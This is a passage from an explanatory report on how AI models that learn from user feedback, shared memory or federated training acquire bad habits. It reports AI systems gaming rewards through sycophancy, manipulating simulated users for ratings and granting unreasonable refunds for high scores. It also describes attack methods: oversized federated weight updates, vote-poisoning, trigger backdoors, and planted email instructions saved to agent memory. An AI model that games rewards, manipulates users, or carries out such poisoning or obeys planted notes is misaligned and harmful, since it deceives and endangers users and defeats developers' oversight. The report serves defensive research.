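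Cursor's argument depends on that "if". In the GPT-4o case, the reward was faulty because it accurately measured real users' approval, and people often approve of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 participants. In one, people read an AI's response to an invented dispute, and in the other they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic AI rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Cursor's argument predicts that users would report such behaviour as a bug, but a developer who trained on those ratings would have received praise for it.

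Training can also produce behavior that goes beyond flattery. In the simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate users into giving positive ratings, and standard evaluations may not detect the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the result shows that this incentive can produce manipulation, but not how often it would with real people.

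Cursor's argument still has some merit. Real users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within a weekend, but they did so by complaining in public, whereas the thumbs-up data had been favorable. Cursor's staff caught the problem with Composer's clarifying questions by tracking how often it made edits, while the reward was encouraging it to make fewer. Live use helped in both cases because people looked at evidence that the reward left out.

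Programming probably gives better feedback than personal advice, because users are annoyed by a crash immediately but may feel wonderful about bad marriage advice for months. Even so, Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and some bad code takes longer to cause trouble. A skipped security scan would give users nothing to complain about, so both of Cursor's measures of user satisfaction could improve. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, since users will then judge finished work. That should help with faults users can see in it.

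### The goblins

The third case was mostly harmless, and it is the best-documented example of a lesson spreading beyond the place where a developer rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's creature metaphors to a feature that let users choose its personality. One option, Nerdy, came with an instruction to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI trained the model to follow this instruction with a reward signal for the right style, which happened to give these metaphors high scores.

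The first clear evidence came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff were checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4 the following year, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

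Staff then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Goblins were far more common with the prompt, but the model also learned to mention them without it. The same weights produced both sets of responses, and nothing in the training penalised goblins when the prompt was absent.

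The habit could then reach the next model through reused outputs. Some of the answers available as training examples now mentioned goblins, and a model that imitates them produces more such answers, which can end up in the next set of examples. OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found related tics, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

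OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell sharply. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning such creatures. The instruction suppressed the words without removing the tendency, and users who wanted the goblins back could delete it.

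OpenAI's explanation is convincing for the Nerdy reward, where it compared answers to the same tasks. The evidence on reused outputs is weaker. The examples contained goblins and the new model produced goblins, but OpenAI does not report training the same model on examples without goblins to see whether the habit disappeared.

It was also lucky that the lesson it had to trace involved "goblin", a rare and funny word that staff could count across millions of responses and filter out of a dataset. Even so, it took about four months from the first count to retire the personality. A habit of leaving out security scans would be far harder to filter from examples that a model has already produced, because no single word marks it.

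### From a faulty score to a general habit

All three cases started with a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for what the developer wants. OpenAI wanted helpful answers and rewarded thumbs-ups. Cursor wanted good code and penalised bad edits, so making no edit scored better than making a risky one. The Nerdy reward was meant to measure playfulness, but it also rewarded mentions of goblins.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, have a general formula for such side effects. Give every answer a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by the covariance of the two:

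change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when training tends to make answers with the trait more likely. It is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population under natural selection. The covariance can be positive even if the reward isn't based on the trait and the trait doesn't help an answer earn the reward, as long as the trait is more common among the answers that earn it.

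In one experiment, a model with half a billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards, was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from "another person". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every hint in a separate test where all the hints were wrong. Deferring to the user had presumably been an easy way for a weak model to get more answers right during training. A frontier model would have less need of hints in arithmetic, but it might still defer to users in areas where it is unsure.

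That experiment also shows a lesson persisting outside the conditions that made it useful, just as the goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o suggests something similar. The company had not paid much attention to people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where an eagerness to please that earned thumbs-ups in ordinary chats could do much more damage.

Reusing a model's outputs as training data then gives a habit more chances to grow. OpenAI describes this only for the goblins, where it happened across model generations. Composer's loop reuses outputs much faster, because each checkpoint's sessions become the training data for the next. If the current checkpoint asks too many questions, the next batch of data will contain more questions, and a faulty reward will have more of them to reinforce.

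None of these cases began with one copy that learned something and taught it to the rest. The invented lesson about the security scan came from a single programmer, and a developer could in principle trace it to that programmer's sessions. GPT-4o's sycophancy came from a small preference for agreement across a vast number of ratings, so deleting any one conversation would have made no difference. The broken tool calls come closest to an exception, since some session must have contained the first one. But Cursor's reward is so noisy that training needs large batches of sessions to make progress, so one unpenalized broken call would not have been enough. The scoring rule failed to penalize the mistake in every session where it occurred.

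This affects which remedies can work. Cursor is considering versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could keep one firm's advice about security scans from reaching a hospital. But if every version used the same reward, each would probably still have learned on its own to ask the clarifying questions.

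## Can an attacker reach every copy through a few of them?

ChatGPT and Composer learned their bad lessons from reward signals that applied to an enormous number of sessions. An attacker usually controls far less, perhaps a few phones, user accounts or documents. In experiments, this has often been enough to change a model that everyone shares, though most of the models were small and some experiments assumed unrealistically many attackers. How much an attacker needs depends on whether they change the weights, contribute training data or write a note in shared memory.

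### Sending changes to the weights

In federated learning, a server combines the weight changes that devices send it. Let W stand for the current weights, n for the number of devices taking part in a round, and Δ₁ to Δₙ for their changes. The standard rule, *federated averaging*, adds the average change to the current weights:

new W = W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Dividing by n gives an ordinary change little influence on the result, but an attacker can offset this by sending a much larger change, because the rule doesn't limit a change's size. Suppose 100 devices take part, one weight is 0.5, and an attacker wants it to be 0.7. If the honest changes roughly cancel out, sending +0.2 moves the weight by only 0.002, while sending +20 moves it by the full 0.2. In general, an attacker who wants the fleet to have the weights X can send n(X − W), which the averaging turns into X − W.

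Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker could plant backdoors in the small models of the time through a few of the participants training them. One backdoor made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Another made a word predictor, like those in phone keyboards, finish a certain sentence with a word the attacker chose. A single attacker who took part in one round of training could make a backdoor work almost 100% of the time without affecting the model's accuracy on its main task. When attackers took part repeatedly, they needed only 8 of 80,000 participants to make the word predictor's backdoor work half the time. Attackers who only altered their training data, without enlarging the changes they sent, had to control at least 50 times as many participants.

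The backdoors faded as honest devices kept training, but even a fairly weak one lasted more than 20 rounds. They faded fastest when the trigger was a common phrase, probably because honest users' data contained the same phrase with other endings, so an attacker would do better to choose a rare phrase.

An obvious remedy is to limit the length of each change, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a method called clipping, in which the server sets a maximum length C and shrinks any longer change to fit:

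clipped Δ = Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/C)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change. After averaging, one device can shift the weights by at most C/n per round, and k devices working together by at most kC/n. If C is 1 and 100 devices take part, a lone attacker can move the weights by at most 0.01 per round, where before there was no limit. But an attacker who took part in every round and always pushed in the same direction could still move the weights a total distance of 1 over 100 rounds, if the honest changes did not counteract it. At one round every five hours, that would take about three weeks. A smaller C would slow the attacker further, but it would also slow honest learning.

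The server can also replace the average with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median of the submitted changes for each weight, or a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. A single huge change then has little effect. But these methods also tend to discard what only a few honest devices have learned, and unusual experience is one of the main reasons to pool learning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that the server has to see each device's change to do this, so it can't also mask individual contributions for privacy.

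### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that research on these attacks had assumed attackers controlled far too many devices, often 20–50% of them. Google's phone keyboard, which learns this way, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of them. They put the realistic limit at about one device in 1,000 for attackers who can only alter a device's data, and one in 10,000 for attackers who alter the weight changes themselves, which requires breaking into the device's software. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which gave them inside knowledge of such systems but also an interest in the answer.

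At those rates, with plain averaging, altered data lowered accuracy on one image task from 83.4% to 81.4%, and altered weight changes lowered it to 73.4%. A ten-point drop seems large when attackers control only one device in 10,000, though Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. Their case is stronger for systems with a simple defence such as clipping, where even attackers who controlled 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

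However, they tested only attacks that make a model worse at everything, not backdoors. In the earlier experiment, 8 of the 80,000 participants were attackers, which is also one in 10,000, so that backdoor would have worked within the realistic limit if the server used plain averaging.

Newer experiments use language models, but they again use large shares of attackers. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) had malicious participants train Llama 3.1 8B on harmful answers. When every participant was honest, a judge model rated 76% of the shared model's replies to harmful requests as safe. With one malicious participant in five, this fell to 21%, while a score for general helpfulness did not fall. With three in ten, it was 15%, and a trimmed mean did no better (11%). A small classifier that recognised malicious changes kept the figure as high as 77%. But the defender had to train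 it beforehand on examples of malicious changes, so it might miss a new kind of attack.

In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on three models with about 7 billion parameters, with up to four attackers among ten participants. One set of attacks made the model write negatively about a topic when a trigger appeared. On Llama 2, these attacks succeeded 44–92% of the time under plain averaging, and two existing defences made little difference. They noticed that attackers with a common goal send more similar changes than honest participants, whose data varies. A defence based on this pattern reduced the success rate to zero on Llama 2, although a few other kinds of attack still worked 15–21% of the time.

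Too much agreement between copies can therefore be a warning sign. But honest copies that have all just learned the same useful lesson might look suspicious too. The method also assumes that attackers are a minority.

Honest training can also wear a backdoor away. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, studied a related arrangement in which outside trainers take turns updating a model. The owner picks trainers at random, checks about 10% of the training steps and penalises trainers who cheat. They prove that an attacker's chance of success then falls towards zero, and in their experiments backdoors were strongly suppressed with no loss of performance. But the defence depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end, because a backdoor planted in the last few steps would have no time to fade. In a fleet that gets new weights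 every few hours, copies would be using the backdoored weights before later training could remove the backdoor, so even one that fades within a week could still do all the damage its maker wanted.

### Voting for a false answer

A developer that trains its model centrally can refuse weight changes from outsiders. But if the model learns from use, the developer still has to accept data from users, some of whom may be attackers.

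Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how an ordinary user might misuse the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Because users can't write the model's answers, the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer only when it is the false one. If the developer later trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement to any user, even one who hasn't asked it to choose at random.

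They tested this on Zephyr 7B, a small open model, with 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them from the attacker. One target was a "wag", an animal that does not exist. When the model had to choose between denying that wags exist and giving an invented description of them, it chose the description 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so such a test would not have revealed the attack.

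Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked what a wag was without offering choices, the model went back to its original kind of answer, even after training on 5,000 examples, 2,000 of them poisoned. False answers reached 16% of replies only when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples.

Insecure code was the exception. With just 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding tasks switched off a check that protects data from interception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. That is a concern for coding assistants, because models also already know how to follow a lesson like "skip the scan".

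These results don't show that the same attack would work on ChatGPT. The researchers simulated the whole feedback process, using a public dataset for the honest votes, and their attack didn't have to get past any company's filters. The effect was also much smaller in multiple-choice tests under a second common training method. A coding assistant like Composer would probably be harder to fool, though not impossible, because its reward depends on what users do with its code. An attacker would have to fake convincing work sessions as well as votes.

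### Why more honest data may not help

The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the total. In the fake-news test, 100 poisoned examples still produced a 73% success rate when Hillel and colleagues mixed them with 10,000 honest ones.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in a far larger experiment. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's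 training data.

The result also held for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

More honest data can average out random errors, but an honest conversation about recipes contains no evidence against a backdoor that appears only after a strange phrase. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result. If a developer trained on ten million sessions a day from its fleet, an attacker who had to supply 0.1% of them would need 10,000 fake sessions, and more as the fleet grew. If 250 were always enough, the attacker would need only one session in 40,000, and a bigger fleet would be no safer.

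Nobody has shown that the same number applies to a model that learns from live use. The main experiment planted a fairly harmless behaviour, gibberish output, which users would notice. A more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that makes a model safe and helpful. In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model they trained from scratch was small by current standards.

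Poisoned data can get into federated learning even when no participant is malicious. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, consider an attacker who publishes poisoned examples online, where honest participants pick them up. With ten participants and 7-billion-parameter models, poisoning 2% of everyone's data made the backdoor work more than 70% of the time. The trigger could be an ordinary word such as "Firstly". Two existing defences kept the success rate near zero while fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but all the defences they tested became much less effective beyond that point, because the poisoned changes were then the norm and a server that looks for outliers could not detect them.

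### Planting a note

With shared memory, the attacker may not even need an account. Suppose an agent reads an email claiming that its user wants a copy of every invoice to be sent to a certain address. Without memory, the agent might leak one invoice, but with memory it might save the claim as the user's preference and keep leaking invoices long after the email has left its context.

That example comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tracks poisoned text through an agent's memory. In each run, the researchers added an attacker's instruction to something the agent read during one task, such as a document or message, and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Every task started with a fresh context, so the instruction could affect later tasks only through memory.

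They measured its effect in two ways. *Behavioural reach* is the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. *Task-level behavioural reach* is the share of all later tasks in which it did so. For example, if the agent forwarded invoices in two of ten later tasks in one run and in none of ten in another, behavioural reach across the two runs would be 50% and task-level reach 10%.

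The table shows results for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The "refined" figures are for instructions that another AI model rewrote to suit the memory system, using feedback from trial runs.

| Memory system | Behavioural reach, plain | Behavioural reach, refined | Task-level reach, plain | Task-level reach, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 8% | 9% |
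| Letta | 17% | 51% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 20% | 30% |

All five systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees, and much of the difference comes from how they handle ordinary notes. Mem0 uses a language model to pick out facts worth keeping, and the plain instruction got into its memory in only 61% of runs, compared with at least 98% for the others. Graphiti nearly always stored the instruction, but it usually gives the agent short facts about how things are related instead of the original text, so the instruction came back in only a third of later tasks. Letta has a core memory that the agent sees every time. Its two measures are almost equal, which suggests that once an instruction took hold, it affected most of the tasks that followed.

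The poison also spread within memory. An agent that followed a planted instruction might record what it had done, creating a new note that contained the same instruction. When agents retrieved poisoned text in a later task, it included these derived notes 18–40% of the time, or 37–63% for refined instructions. Deleting the original may therefore not be enough. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents wrote new skill files based on old ones. Removing the harmful original files recovered little of the lost performance. Removing every file derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

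Notes can become more convincing as agents rewrite them. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. An agent with misaligned aims could also leave harmful notes without any attacker.

The agents in the table started with an empty memory. Agents in real use will have accumulated many harmless notes, which compete with the poisoned ones. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from different areas of work, task-level reach was at most about 5%, and Letta's fell to zero. With Memora, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, and one success would be enough if the goal were to steal a password.

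MemoryDojo tests one agent at a time, each with its own memory, but the results probably apply to shared memory too. Each task begins with a fresh context, so the agent reads its stored notes much as another instance sharing the store would. A company could stop instances from writing poisoned notes directly to its organisation-wide store by making the store read-only, as Anthropic's service allows. But a poisoned note could still get in if a process like dreaming rewrote the store using notes from many sessions and nobody reviewed the result.

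### Comparing the ways in

| Way in | What the attacker needs | Who receives the lesson | What an overseer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | Control of the training software on some devices | Every device in the federated scheme | A long list of numbers from each device, or only the combined total |
| Feedback and training data | User accounts, or text that a developer will collect | Every copy of the next checkpoint | The poisoned examples, among all the honest ones |
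| Shared memory | A message or document that an agent will read | Every instance that uses the store | The note and any notes derived from it |

Shared memory is the easiest of these to poison, but it usually has the narrowest reach, and it leaves evidence a person can read. Direct weight changes give the attacker the most power per participant, though breaking into devices is expensive and clipping removes much of the advantage.

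Attacks through feedback and training data are probably the greatest worry for a developer that wants a whole fleet to learn from use. The attacker needs only the access that any user or website owner already has, and a successful attack reaches every copy. The developer can search its data for poisoned examples, but it would have to know what to look for. Behavior that depends on a hidden trigger can also go unnoticed in a staged release, since the early users are unlikely to type the trigger by chance.

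## Can harmless experience make every copy less safe?

AI agents can become less careful even when no attacker interferes and everything they learn from is harmless. An agent that mostly does ordinary jobs learns a lot about how to complete tasks and little about when to stop. The clearest evidence comes from agents that keep notes. Updating a model's weights carries a similar risk, because a habit learned in one narrow area can spread to others, or pass between models through data that seems unrelated. Nobody appears to have tested any of this in AI copies that share what they learn.

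### Notes about getting things done

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose weights never change. After each task, the agent writes a short note on what happened and stores it in memory. When a new task arrives, the software finds the three most relevant notes and gives them to the model along with the task. Any change in behaviour therefore has to come from the notes.

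The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, either on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and measured how often the agents carried them out. The benchmarks BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench tested web agents, and SafeAgentBench tested household agents. The table shows these rates before and after the agents had notes.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
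|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

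Some of these increases are too small to mean much on their own, but the rate rose in all 21 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much safer than the other models on BrowserART before and after, but its rate grew by about the same proportion as GPT-4o's (35%).

In those tests the memory was fixed in advance. When the agents instead kept adding notes as they worked, harmful compliance rose sharply at first and then stayed high. No model returned to its starting level, and safety was still declining in longer runs of more than 800 steps.

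The content of the notes did the damage, not the length they added to the prompt. Because long prompts can distract a model, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by removing the notes and padding the agent's standing instructions until the prompt was as long as it had been with them. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's rate was 37% at the start, 51% with notes it had gathered as it went along, and 38% with padding. Claude's rates were 17%, 22% and 17%. The other three models in this test showed much the same pattern.

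The researchers also examined cases where adding notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, half of these cases came from notes that described generic steps for completing a task. Another 45% came from notes about actions that are fine in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house. In the remaining 5%, the notes had fixed a formatting error that used to stop the agent from finishing. Formatting fixes accounted for a larger share of cases in the household tests, at 18–39% depending on the model. In these formatting cases, the agents had become more competent at a harmful task, which is a real problem but a different one from losing caution.

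Zhao and colleagues conclude that stored experience teaches agents to act rather than decline. Harmless tasks never call for a refusal, so a memory built from them contains only examples of going ahead. Retrieving more notes for each task made the agents less safe, even though every note was harmless. Likewise, a coding assistant with a memory full of successful releases would have very few examples of holding code back.

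An obvious remedy is to store refusals as well. The researchers added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled which notes came from them. Notes on harmful tasks they had completed made the agents even more dangerous. Notes on refusals largely prevented the rise in harmful compliance, even when the memory also contained notes on completed harmful tasks. But the agents then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they started refusing those too.

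### One generous refund

An agent can also lose its caution suddenly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent with a memory and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

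That collapse was seen in only ten test queries, so its details are anecdotal, but a larger test supports the mechanism. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each of which made a bad shortcut look successful. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases with these histories in memory, and never without them. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers designed the histories to be tempting, so agents in normal use would presumably go wrong far less often.

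The same team let a coding agent build up strategies over three rounds of fixing real software bugs. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate to only 66.9%.

Training on harmless work can also change a model's weights in ways that make it less cautious. Shao and colleagues tested models that improve by setting themselves coding problems and solving them. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but the models gradually became less safe over 200 steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

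Not all experience has this effect. In a later paper, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers followed agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no clear loss of safety from what the agents picked up there. In their other tests of agents with memories, however, safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

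### When a narrow habit spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure answers to coding tasks and found that its behaviour changed far outside programming. The model suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where narrow training makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions.

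Insecure code can do harm, but a developer could easily reward it by accident because users rarely notice a missing security check. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since produced the effect by rewarding models for cheating on harmless tasks, and even by training them on examples that each look innocent. If a faulty reward taught a fleet to cut corners in code, the copies might also behave worse in other kinds of work.

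Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these datasets, they also trained second versions on the same prompts with good answers. These versions showed almost no misalignment, so narrow training alone is not enough to cause it.

It is also less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both of their training runs. They point out that the original figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results. The figure was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. But the two consistently affected models were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, so the good results from small models may not apply to frontier ones.

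Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task first and became misaligned later. Stopping training between those two points avoided the misalignment and kept 93% of the new skill on average. They had no access to intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller steps removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of performance.

But a fleet that keeps learning has no natural stopping point. If every update starts from the previous checkpoint, many short updates might add up to the long training that causes trouble. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested a different defence, blocking during training the internal features that cause misalignment. It worked, but the misalignment could return when training continued for a long time.

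Developers can also use *inoculation*, which presents the bad behaviour during training as permitted, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), using a version of this earlier in training cut misalignment outside the training area from 41% to 17%.

The most worrying results for pooled learning come from tests that diluted harmful training data with harmless data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes that were 80% normal and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when they changed the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In a similar test, GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code looked fine on ordinary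 questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when its instructions resembled a coding task. Neither inoculation nor further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour fully removed the problem.

Several methods reduce emergent misalignment, but none reliably eliminates it. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a bad character already present in the model, while others think the model learns the intent that the examples imply.

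### Traits that travel in unrelated data

The goblin habit in OpenAI's models may have reached a new model through example answers that mentioned goblins, which the company could filter out. A trait can also spread through data that never mentions it, without any copy trying to pass on its goals. Cloud and colleagues discovered this *subliminal learning* in 2025 and published their paper in Nature in 2026. They gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal.

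Misaligned teachers passed on some of their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* quotes a sceptic, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who suspects the filter missed related clues. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers can't identify which ones are linked to a trait.

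Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) sets out its core. The teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's training on the trait changes its weights by a small amount, d (a list with one entry for each weight). The student then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated task. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each of those outputs. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, and one small training step to close the gap changes the student's weights by:

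student's change = ηJᵀJd

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To find out whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply the two models' changes weight by weight and add up the results:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. This means the student's first step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the unrelated task is. The step moves the student at least partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs (Jd = 0).

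For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models with just two weights, a and b. Each model's preference for owls depends only on b, and its output on a number task is a + b. Training on owls raises the teacher's b by 0.2, which also raises its number output by 0.2. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect its output equally, so training raises each by 0.1 to match the teacher. The increase in b also strengthens the student's preference for owls. If b had no effect on the student's number output, the same training would have left that preference unchanged, which is why it matters that the two models start out the same.

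The theorem assumes that the teacher has changed only slightly and that the student takes a single small step. Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* stresses that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps still point towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match three meaningless extra outputs of the teacher, yet it then recognised 55% of digits, against 10% by chance. About 78% of its steps helped it recognise digits, though each only very slightly. When the researchers removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%.

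Copies in a fleet meet the shared-start condition exactly because they all begin from one checkpoint. Suppose a developer lets some copies adapt their own weights for a few hours, then trains the original checkpoint on their transcripts. These copies are teachers whose weights have barely moved from the student's starting point, which is close to what the theorem assumes. If the copies' weights haven't changed, d is zero and the theorem predicts no transfer. But Cloud and colleagues' effect also occurs when a written instruction gives the teacher its liking for owls. A habit that began in a shared memory file might therefore enter the weights through transcripts that never mention it, even after someone has deleted the file.

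### How much gets through?

Recent experiments have passed on traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) adjusted a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game by hacking it. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training and at most 7.3% for students of an unmodified teacher. In another test, a teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

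In the chess test, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or symbols, which carry much more information than finished text. A developer training on its own model's outputs could use these probabilities, but one working from saved transcripts might not have them. In a third test, ordinary text was enough to pass on part of a skill. After a student learned from its teacher's answers to questions unrelated to counting letters, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

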